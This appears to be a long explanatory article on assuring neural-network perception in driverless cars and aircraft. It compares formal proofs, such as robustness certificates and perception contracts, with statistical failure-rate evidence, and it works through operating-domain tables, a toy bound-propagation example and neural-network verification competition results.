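# Assuring learned perception: formal proof and statistical evidence

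## What learned perception does and what it means to assure it

Learned perception uses a neural network to turn raw camera, lidar or radar data into estimates such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". Lane-keeping systems, automatic braking and driverless taxis depend on it, and engineers are testing it for taxiing and landing aircraft. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large collection of labelled examples. No programmer writes the rules it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and it sometimes confuses the two. To assure learned perception is to give an independent assessor good reason to believe that its errors will not cause unacceptable harm in the conditions of use. Some researchers want that reason to be a mathematical proof, while others think only measured failure rates can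 provide it.

### The perception and control loop

The perception network is one part of a loop. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into a sensor, the perception network, a controller and the dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle's motion. Its example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway centreline.

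At some instant the aircraft has a true state: it is 2 metres left of the centreline, say, with its nose pointing 5 degrees further left. The camera captures an image. That image depends on the true state, but also on the angle of the sun, rain on the lens and how worn the paint is. The network turns the image into a state estimate, perhaps 1.6 metres and 4 degrees. The controller, which in this case is a few lines of ordinary code, multiplies the two estimated numbers by fixed gains and steers right by the result. The aircraft moves, this gives a new true state, and the camera takes its next image from there. In symbols, with *s* for the true state, *e* for everything else that affects the picture, *ŝ* for the estimate and *u* for the command:

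image = camera(*s*, *e*); *ŝ* = network(image); *u* = controller(*ŝ*); next *s* = motion(*s*, *u*)

The safety requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, which means |cross-track error| ≤ *d*, where cross-track error is the sideways distance from the centreline. This requirement applies to the true state *s*, but the controller has only the estimate *ŝ*.

Each command changes the next image, so two networks with the same average size of error can steer the aircraft to quite different places, depending on the pattern of their errors. If a network always puts the aircraft 1 metre too far to the right, the controller steers until the estimated offset is zero, which leaves the aircraft 1 metre to the left of the line for as long as the bias lasts. Errors of 1 metre that jump from side to side between images move the aircraft much less, because a heavy aircraft hardly responds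 before the next correction arrives.

The other standard problem is braking a car for a pedestrian. In the emergency-braking benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a trained network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a front camera, and a second trained network turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking command 20 times a second. Driverless cars use a longer chain of processing steps. The reference system in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) also locates the car on a map, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path, while a separate monitoring channel can reject the plan and switch to a fallback.

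### Kinds of perception error

The car's network can miss a real object (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive, or "ghost"). It can misclassify an object, such as labelling a cyclist as a parked motorcycle, and the car may then plan as if the cyclist will stay put. It can get the position or speed wrong, or report a pedestrian correctly but a second too late. These categories overlap. A large position error can count as a miss at the true location plus a ghost at the false one, according to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), and a late detection is a series of misses followed by a correct report. The taxiing aircraft's network outputs only position and heading, so nearly all its errors are in those two values.

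Whether any of these errors causes harm depends on the situation. A falsely detected pedestrian in the next lane may have no effect, while one straight ahead can trigger hard, dangerous braking. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) defines an error as safety-relevant only when it changes a safety decision made by the software that plans the car's motion.

The danger of a missed detection depends on how the car brakes as well as how far away the object is. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, introduces the subject by saying that a miss close to the car is generally hazardous and a miss far away is benign. A worked example in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) shows an exception. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 20 or 25 metres ahead, the car will hit it even with perfect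 perception. At 30 metres the car could just have stopped, so a miss there causes the collision. For a car that brakes harder and stops in about 20 metres, the critical distance is shorter. This ranking of misses is only a rough guide, because detecting a pedestrian at 20 metres still lowers the speed of the impact, which may decide whether the pedestrian lives.

The timing of misses also matters. In one case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. A tracker, which remembers objects from one image to the next, drops the vehicle after it goes undetected in nine consecutive images, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 20 images a second, those fourteen misses take 0.7 seconds, whereas fourteen scattered over a minute would be harmless.

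Common accuracy scores do not show how dangerous an error is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a scene from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, in which the detector found five of nine objects and reported none that did not exist. Its precision, the share of reported objects that are real, was therefore 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist with whom a collision would probably have been fatal, and the paper's safety score for the scene is zero. More recent work, such as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), rates an error by how hard the car must brake or swerve because of it.

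A dangerous miss is an error that leaves the vehicle unable to avoid harm, whether the network overlooked a pedestrian, misplaced her or detected her too late. An assessor needs to count dangerous misses, but the records do not always allow it. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a safety classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or failed to intervene when it should have. They found that even when an assessor tries to use such logs cautiously, the resulting reliability claim can be dangerously optimistic. Setting a maximum error in metres does not solve the problem either, because whether an error of a given size is safe depends on the traffic.

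### Formal and statistical guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every case a model allows. For example: *from every starting position within 2 metres of the centreline, and with every estimate that is off by at most half a metre, the aircraft stays on the taxiway.*

A statistical guarantee, or statistical assurance, is a bound on the failure rate, inferred from sampled data at a stated confidence level. For example, if a car had no dangerous miss in 3,000 pedestrian encounters sampled at random from the streets where it will drive, we can say with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. A car that failed once per 1,000 encounters on average would have only about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power 3,000) of getting through 3,000 without a failure. The confidence level describes the procedure. If people repeated the sampling many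 times, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would be true.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write the statistical form of the guarantee as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the claimed maximum error rate and δ is the risk that the sample was misleading.

The two kinds of guarantee have different limits. The proof about the aircraft covers the worst case inside its model, however rare, but does not cover an estimate that is off by a whole metre. The statistical bound accounts for whatever happened on the sampled streets, including failures from causes no engineer had thought of, but it does not rule out any particular accident or apply to other streets.

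### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

In ordinary formal verification, engineers check a program against a written specification. For a sorting program, the specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write that a verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The tool then reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually supplies a counterexample.

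Learned perception makes the property, the environment and the system all hard to handle. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no specification to check the network against. Burton (2022) notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that the training data stands in for one. City traffic is also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the variables that matter, and a model loose enough to be safe would allow so many impossible situations that the tool would overwhelm engineers with false alarms. The network itself has far too many parameters for most verification tools, and its developers keep retraining it.

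Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, argues that the deeper difference lies in the data. An ordinary proof covers all inputs. But nobody expects a vision network to work on all possible images, most of which are noise, so a proof about one must be limited to a specified set of data. Wing points out that this is circular, because the assumptions made about unseen data are likely to be the same ones used to build the network. She suggests avoiding the circularity with an independent check, for which statistical tools are the obvious candidates.

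Established software methods check for faults such as a division by zero or a pointer to the wrong piece of memory. They remain useful for the computer and the code that run a neural network, but the code can run correctly while the network misses a pedestrian. An assessor can at least consider it possible that conventional safety software has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think assessors cannot do the same for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find.

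### Two positions and a mixture

Researchers in formal methods accept most of this and propose proving something else. Sanjit Seshia's group at Berkeley proposes specifying the whole vehicle instead of the network. The specification might require the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object, which can be stated without referring to pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit, applies the idea by testing a perception component only as part of the closed loop. Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois works with perception contracts, which state how far the estimate may be from the truth. Engineers then prove the vehicle safe, assuming the contract holds. Corina Păsăreanu, at Carnegie Mellon and NASA, derives the conditions that a network's outputs must meet for the whole system to be safe. Yasser Shoukry's group at the University of California, Irvine models the camera, so that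 a proof can cover the steps from the aircraft's position through the image to the steering.

On this view, sufficient evidence is a proof that the whole vehicle has a given property under explicit assumptions, plus a way to check those assumptions. The main argument for this view is that testing cannot rule out failures in untested cases. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, ask for guarantees against "reasonably complete scenarios", but acknowledge that existing methods do not scale to systems with complex learned perception. Mitra and colleagues concede that guarantees based on contracts and similar abstractions hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow set of operating conditions.

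The statistical position predates the networks now used for perception. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that where engineers state other risks in numbers, they should do the same for software and have to demonstrate those numbers. They objected to relying on proof because it applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real product in the real world. They also argued that testing is limited. An observer who has seen a system run for some time without failure, and has no other information, should give only even odds that it will run as long again. Expecting a billion hours of failure-free operation therefore requires first observing a billion such hours. They concluded that no available method could validate the most extreme requirements for complex software.

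Machine learning has strengthened the case for measurement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on autonomous vehicles, argues that learned components rule out most established ways of gaining assurance and so make evidence from operation more important. Simon Burton, then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, starts from the ideal claim that the output meets the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions. Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so one has to infer the rate of remaining failures from evidence. On the statistical view, evidence is therefore sufficient if it shows a failure rate below a stated limit, at a stated confidence, on inputs that represent real use. The main objection, which Burton also raises, is that no one knows the true distribution of inputs on the road, so any measured rate is an approximation. *On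 the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, criticizes much industry practice on related grounds, arguing that a developer can test every scenario on a list and still not know the probability of a crash.

Both sides need to know how large the errors of *ŝ* can be in real conditions, and both have to learn this from data. They disagree mainly about whether those conditions can be described well enough for a proof to apply to the road. If they can, a proof removes a great deal of testing, because it covers every combination of position, speed and error that the model allows. Otherwise, the proof may be valid but irrelevant to real driving.

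Many researchers now combine proof with statistical evidence. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mitra describes a proof that the vehicle is safe if the network's error stays within certain bounds, followed by a statistical guarantee about how well a given network meets those bounds. Suppose engineers prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway whenever the network's estimate is within half a metre of the truth. They then sample complete taxi runs and find, with 95% confidence, that the network breaks the half-metre limit on fewer than one run in 10,000. If the model of the aircraft is right, they can claim with the same confidence that the aircraft leaves the taxiway on fewer than one run in 10,000. This combined claim is statistical and can be no more certain than the measurement it relies on. The proof lets engineers count half-metre errors, which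 are much easier to observe than accidents.

Looking back in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini also recommended designing systems from the start for both formal proof and statistical testing. They said they would now put more weight on how confident anyone can be in a claim. Bensalem and colleagues likewise want to combine analysis of the whole system with statistical guarantees for the network, which they would run alongside a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs.

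### The order of an assessment

An assessor first establishes which errors the claim counts as dangerous, how rare they must be, and the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds the claim covers. Without these details, the assessor can't state a theorem to prove or decide which test results count as failures. The assessor then checks what any proofs cover. A proof may cover small changes to pixels, every image that a model of the scene and camera can produce, or every estimate within a contract. Each proof depends on its model, so the assessor next compares that model with the world.

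Whatever the proofs leave open has to be measured, so the assessor examines the test results, whether the data covered the ODD, and how the vehicle handles inputs unlike those in training. The assessor then looks beyond the single network to the rest of the vehicle, checking whether lidar and radar fail at the same moments as the camera and how much harm a perception error can still do if a simpler, trusted monitor is able to override it. Finally, the assessor compares the whole argument with the record of crashes and recalls, and with the evidence that regulators accept.

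## Stating the requirement and the operating conditions

A verification tool cannot check the obvious requirement for a pedestrian detector, that it report every pedestrian in every image, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. A formula would have to be true for a child half hidden by a parked van and false for a dummy in a shop window. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes specifying perception with simulators, adds that anyone who could determine the number and positions of pedestrians in an image without mistakes would already have solved the detection problem.

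Experience also supports Wing's point that a proof has to leave out most possible images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that a tool that starts from all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts reject because no camera would record them.

### Describing the input with a second network

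Cheng and colleagues tried to learn the missing description. They wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left" about an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next point for the car to steer towards. "The road bends right" cannot be written as a formula over pixels either, so they trained a small second network to recognise it. This recogniser takes as input the values of neurons in one of the driving network's last layers, not the image itself.

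The researchers then checked whether any combination of values in that layer made the recogniser output "bends right" while the remaining layers steered far left. This calculation left out the earlier layers, which contain most of the neurons. To exclude absurd combinations, the researchers allowed only values within the limits seen in training data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. A monitor in the car has to check that the values stay within those limits.

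With this set-up they proved that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, and suspected the network itself was at fault. For other properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the recogniser did little better than chance, probably because the last layers had already discarded information that steering did not need.

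Even the successful proof covers only images in which the recogniser detects the bend. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows the condition and the recogniser misses it, and conclude that the safety claim holds only with probability 1 − γ. The formal guarantee is therefore statistical, and it is no stronger than the test of the recogniser.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the idea to "specification networks", which regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV might publish as common references. Developers could then all prove the same property, though any blind spot in the reference network would affect all their proofs. *CAMUS* instead uses a simulator whose settings fix how many pedestrians a scene contains and where they stand, so a tool can compare the network's answer with those settings. The proof then applies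 only to pedestrians as the simulator draws them.

### Moving the requirement to the vehicle

Seshia's group proposes specifying the whole vehicle instead. A lane-keeping car, for instance, must stay between the lane boundaries. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) work backwards from this requirement. They use the steering code and the physics of the car to compute how far the estimates of sideways position and heading can stray before the car could leave the lane. These limits are the requirement on perception, in metres and degrees. In simulations of a car and a farm robot, the real network's estimates fell within the limits in over 90% of cases under some conditions and much less often under others. Designers can use such results to decide which conditions to include in the ODD.

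The same step works for pedestrians. *The missing link* cites an example in which the vehicle requirement "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" leads to the perception requirement that estimated positions lie within 50 cm of the true ones. Checking this requires knowing the true positions. The people who label the test recordings decide whether a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, so the requirement still depends on a definition of "pedestrian", which is now in their instructions and judgement.

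No detector keeps within 50 cm every time. The requirement therefore also needs a rate.

### A target rate

Suppose the developer of a driverless car claims at most one dangerous miss per 100 million one-kilometre segments driven inside the ODD:

P(a segment contains a dangerous miss | inside the ODD) ≤ 10⁻⁸

Counting segments gives the assessor trials that each pass or fail. Fourteen consecutive missed frames in front of one stopped car count as one failed segment, not fourteen failures.

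US crash rates help show how strict this requirement is. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 36,297 fatal crashes in 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or about 0.68 per 100 million kilometres. This is the latest full count. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives only an early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles (0.63 per 100 million kilometres), compared with 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024.

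The target thus allows about one and a half times as many dangerous misses as human drivers have fatal crashes. But most dangerous misses would not kill anyone. In 2024 American drivers had about 46 injury crashes for every fatal one. If dangerous misses led to deaths in the same proportion, a car that just met the target would have about one fatal crash from this cause in 4.7 billion kilometres, roughly a thirtieth of the human rate from all causes. If every dangerous miss killed someone, the car would have more fatal crashes than human drivers, even before counting planning errors and brake failures. The human rate covers all roads, all weather and drunk drivers, so an assessor would prefer the rate for people driving in the car's own ODD.

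### From the target to the detector

*The missing link* connects a crash rate to the performance of a detector. For each hazard it multiplies three factors:

crash rate ≤ (how often the situation arises) × (how often perception fails badly enough in it) × (how often such a failure ends in a crash)

In the paper's worked example, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The paper assumes one such approach every 500 metres. A crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 in an approach. The paper cautiously treats every approach with that many misses as a crash, so the last factor, the probability of a crash given those misses, is 1.

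The middle factor is estimated from data. In the KITTI recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded frames. The 99% upper confidence bounds on these rates are 6.7% and 11%. At these upper bounds, if the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common crowded scenes are gives roughly one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres, which is 20,000 times the target rate.

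Much of that gap comes from the small sample. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of the bound because the estimate for them rests on only 67 frames and is therefore very uncertain, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. With the measured miss rates and no allowance for sampling error, the same formula gives about one crash per 850,000 kilometres, still more than 100 times the target rate.

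A developer can also run the calculation backwards, from the target failure rate to the miss rate the detector is allowed. If this hazard used up the whole allowance, the car could fail in one approach in 200 million. If misses were independent, a detector that overlooks the car ahead in 3.5% of frames would be good enough. The independence assumption makes this requirement too lenient. *The missing link* concedes that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably go on missing it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in a million is of a kind the detector never recognises. The car meets one every 500,000 kilometres, which is 200 times the target rate, however well the detector handles everything else. A perception requirement therefore has to limit repeated misses of the same object, as well as the share of frames the detector gets wrong.

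### Writing down the operating conditions

The target applies only "inside the ODD", so someone has to define the ODD precisely enough to tell whether a given kilometre counts. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for road vehicles, does this with a table. Working at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Werner, Christensen and colleagues adapted the table for aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Each row gives an attribute, a set of values and whether the ODD includes or excludes them. The attributes cover scenery, the environment (such as weather and radio links) and moving things, including the vehicle itself.

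Including a value means including it in combination with every other included value. If a car's table includes night, rain and unlit streets, the developer claims that the car is safe on an unlit street on a rainy night. Under an excluded condition, the operator must not use the system or must switch it off. Developers assume that attributes missing from the table have no effect, and they must check this. The format cannot link rows, so it cannot express "rain, but only below 30 km/h". Werner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also acknowledge that the table cannot describe how conditions change over time.

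The ODD also determines what the sensors must do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) lists the capabilities that each condition requires and the directions in which the car must have them. Its method rejects a design that can detect vehicles but has too little coverage in a required direction. The paper cites earlier work that derived detection ranges and angles from the layout of motorway entrances. Its own case study uses invented parameters, so it demonstrates the method but gives no evidence about a real car.

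### A separate domain for the learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for a second table that covers only the machine-learning component. It uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the component alone, whereas car engineers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle. A network needs its own table because its inputs are sensor data rather than airspace or weather.

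Werner and colleagues apply this to PYCASX, a program that warns pilots of collisions. It uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. One network advises pilots whether to climb or descend, and these are some of the entries for the whole system and for that network:

| Attribute | Whole system | Climb-or-descend network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | replaced by height difference from the other aircraft, −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
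| Adverse weather | excluded | no entry |
| Climb or descent rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | the same |
| GPS error | no entry | none |
| Pilot's reaction time | no entry | 0 seconds |

The last two rows show how an ODD limits what later evidence can cover. Werner and colleagues set the reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research, and the GPS error to zero because GPS is usually accurate. Even strong evidence about this network will therefore not cover a pilot who takes five seconds to respond.

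The component's table has two extra columns, one for the sensor each value comes from and one for the distribution, which is how often each value within the range occurs. A measured failure rate applies in operation only if the operating data follow the same distribution. Werner and colleagues could fill in the distribution column only for attributes with a single permitted value, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have yet to collect.

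### What the attributes leave open

PYCASX is an easy case because its inputs are positions and speeds from GPS and radio. In a camera system, rain affects the network only by changing the picture, and "light rain" covers a huge variety of pictures. The sky may be evenly grey, or a low sun may reflect off wet asphalt. There may be drops on the lens or pedestrians under umbrellas.

Suppose a detector has one dangerous miss per billion kilometres under a grey sky and one per million in low sun on a wet road. If low sun makes up 0.1% of the driving in light rain, the overall rate is 0.2 per 100 million kilometres, well within the target. At 5%, it is about 5 per 100 million, five times the target. Both cases are inside the same ODD, so an assessor who reads only the table of attributes can't tell them apart and also needs to know how the developer chose the test drives.

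The evidence does not establish a crash rate outside the operational design domain (ODD). The stopped-car example covers only the conditions of the KITTI recordings, which are clear summer days in a small German city, so its bound of one crash per 5,000 kilometres does not apply at night or in snow. Similarly, a proof whose model assumes dry asphalt does not cover braking on ice.

### Leaving the ODD

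The vehicle therefore has to detect when it leaves the ODD. A map and a GPS position show whether a car is still in its permitted district, and its speed is easy to measure. Weather and light are harder, because the car often assesses them with the same sensors they impair. If fine spray blurs the camera's picture, the pedestrian detector may miss people while the weather classifier, using the same picture, reports a dull, dry day. A separate rain sensor helps with rain but not with glare.

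Cheng and colleagues proposed a monitor that checks whether neuron values stay within the limits seen in training. Values outside those limits can be a sign that the car has left the ODD. But the monitor depends on the network it is supposed to check, and an unfamiliar image can still produce values within the limits.

Timing also matters, because a car can't stop instantly at the edge of a fog bank. Ferreira and Fallahi describe monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict what the car does before its performance becomes unsafe. If there is no driver to take over, the system must then bring the car to a safe state.

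The target counts only segments inside the ODD, so it does not cover failures of this process. Suppose the car leaves the ODD undetected in one kilometre per million, and one in twenty of those kilometres contains a dangerous miss. That adds five dangerous misses per 100 million kilometres, five times the number the target allows inside the ODD. The assessor needs a second claim about how often undetected exits happen and how much harm they cause.

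### Narrow domains and how to widen them

A developer who can't support a claim can shrink the ODD until the claim looks easy to support. For example, a shuttle that runs at 15 km/h on a private road in dry daylight may well meet the target but may be of little use.

A smaller ODD has fewer kinds of scene to model or collect, and probably a lower failure rate, but it does not reduce the amount of testing needed to demonstrate a given rate. Showing one dangerous miss or fewer per 100 million segments with 95% confidence, by sampling alone, takes about 300 million segments without a failure, whether the car drives on one road or in a whole country. The car can also leave a small ODD in more ways. If it may drive only in the dry, it has to detect every shower and stop safely, which makes the claim about exits harder to support.

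Developers usually answer the objection that a narrow ODD makes a system useless by widening the ODD in stages, perhaps from dry daylight to rain and then to night. Some formal methods can help by computing the conditions under which the vehicle stays safe. Werner and colleagues note that the component's ODD can be wider than the system's, and that training on a broader range of data can improve a network. A developer can therefore train the network on rain before claiming that the car is safe in rain. The argument in *The missing link* also suits this approach because its structure stays the same when the developer replaces the detector. The developer only has to measure the frame-level miss rates again and redo the calculation with them.

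The reply works only if each stage counts as a new claim. A billion kilometres driven in dry weather without a dangerous miss do not bound the failure rate in rain. If the developer retrains the network to handle rain, the dry-weather record applies only to the old network, so the assessor has to ask for new dry-weather tests as well.

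## Proving that small pixel changes do not alter the output

Most proofs about vision networks start from a single image and show that no pixel change below a stated size alters the network's output. This avoids having to define an object such as a pedestrian in pixels. Such a proof is called a pixel-norm certificate.

Research on such certificates began after two groups independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make an image classifier give a wrong answer, even when a person could not see the difference (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). An attacker can find these "adversarial examples" with little computation, but they rarely arise by chance.

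### The property and two ways of measuring change

Write *f* for the network, *x* for the image and ε for the largest change allowed. The network is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x′* whose distance from *x* is at most ε

If the network outputs a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the property is that the number changes by no more than a stated tolerance.

Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) in steps of 1/255, or one grey level. Researchers mostly measure the distance between two images using either the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

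A 224×224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Brightening every value by one grey level (1/255) gives an L∞ distance of 0.004 and an L2 distance of 1.52 (√150,528 ÷ 255). Changing only one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures. A small L∞ limit therefore allows a faint change to every value but no strong change to any, while an L2 limit of 1 allows one value to change from 0 to 1 or every value to change by less than one grey level.

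### Exact solving

The early exact methods rely on a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which neurons are "on", the whole network becomes a linear formula, and a standard technique called linear programming can check whether any allowed input with that pattern changes the answer. The difficulty is that *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

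Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, reduced the work by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

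### Bound propagation on a two-neuron network

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. For each neuron, it computes a range that contains every value the neuron can output over all the allowed images.

Take a toy network that looks at two grey pixels, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.5. With an L∞ limit of ε = 0.1, *x*₁ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and *x*₂ anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and one output, *y*:

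*a* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂); *b* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂); *y* = 4*a* − 3*b* − 3.2

A positive *y* means "pedestrian". For the original image, *a* is 1.1, *b* is 0.1 and *y* is 0.9, so the answer is "pedestrian". We want to prove that *y* stays positive for every allowed image.

The simplest version passes ranges forward through the network. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and so does *a*. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so *b* lies between 0 and 0.3. The lower bound on *y* is then 4 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 − 3.2 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the output stays the same. This bound is below the true minimum because it combines the smallest *a*, which requires *x*₁ = 0.5, with the largest *b*, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7, and no image has both.

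Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by writing the neurons as formulas in the pixels. Neuron *a* is always on, so it equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ exactly. Neuron *b* can be on or off, so the method replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it in the range: *b* ≤ 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.075. Substituting both gives

*y* ≥ 1.75*x*₁ + 6.25*x*₂ − 3.425

The right-hand side is smallest when *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.4, where it equals −0.05. This bound is much closer to zero, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness. A tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown", even though the network may well be robust.

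### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem at an undecided neuron and bounds each case separately. In the toy network only *b* is undecided.

- If *b* is off, *y* = 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 3.2, which is at least 0.4.
- If *b* is on, *y* = *x*₁ + 7*x*₂ − 3.2, which is at least 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the certificate holds. In a larger network the tool keeps splitting, drops each branch once its bound is positive, and stops if it finds an image that changes the answer. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but good bounds remove most branches early, and a graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

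### What the tools can now verify

VNN-COMP, the annual contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and runs all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. The best performers combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The contest has grown from 25 sets of problems and eight teams in 2025, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 30 sets and 13 tools in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team led at the University of Illinois and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

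| Network | Input | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 numbers | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (small photographs) | 32×32 image | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 64×64 image | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 classifier | 224×224 image | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 32×32 image | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
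| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52×52 image | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30×30 to 64×64 image | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, often in two or three seconds. VGG-16 is a much larger network, with 138 million parameters. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that methods for checking robustness were still limited in either the number of neurons they could handle or the number of inputs that could change.

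The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and the allowed change was a single grey level, yet the winner failed to solve 77 of the problems. The winning team had designed these problems and left out the easy cases, which partly explains the failures. The number of neurons the change can switch on or off, like *b* in the toy network, matters more. Some of the VGG-16 problems alter only one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons fixed. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems. Those networks use weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers to save computing power, and for 36 of the 45 problems the winner found a small change that altered the answer.

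An assessor also has to consider whether the tools themselves are correct. The contest marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, a leading tool, as incorrect, and one from the winner. It marked none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The 200 vision transformer problems can't easily expose a false proof, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed them, left out nearly all images with known counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, compared with the winner's 123, but the contest marked ten of its answers on other problems as incorrect. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

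### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier whose robustness follows from a theorem. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote, choosing the most common answer. The certificate covers only this vote, so the vehicle has to use it rather than a single run of the network.

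Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and *p*B the probability for the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. The vote stays the same for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

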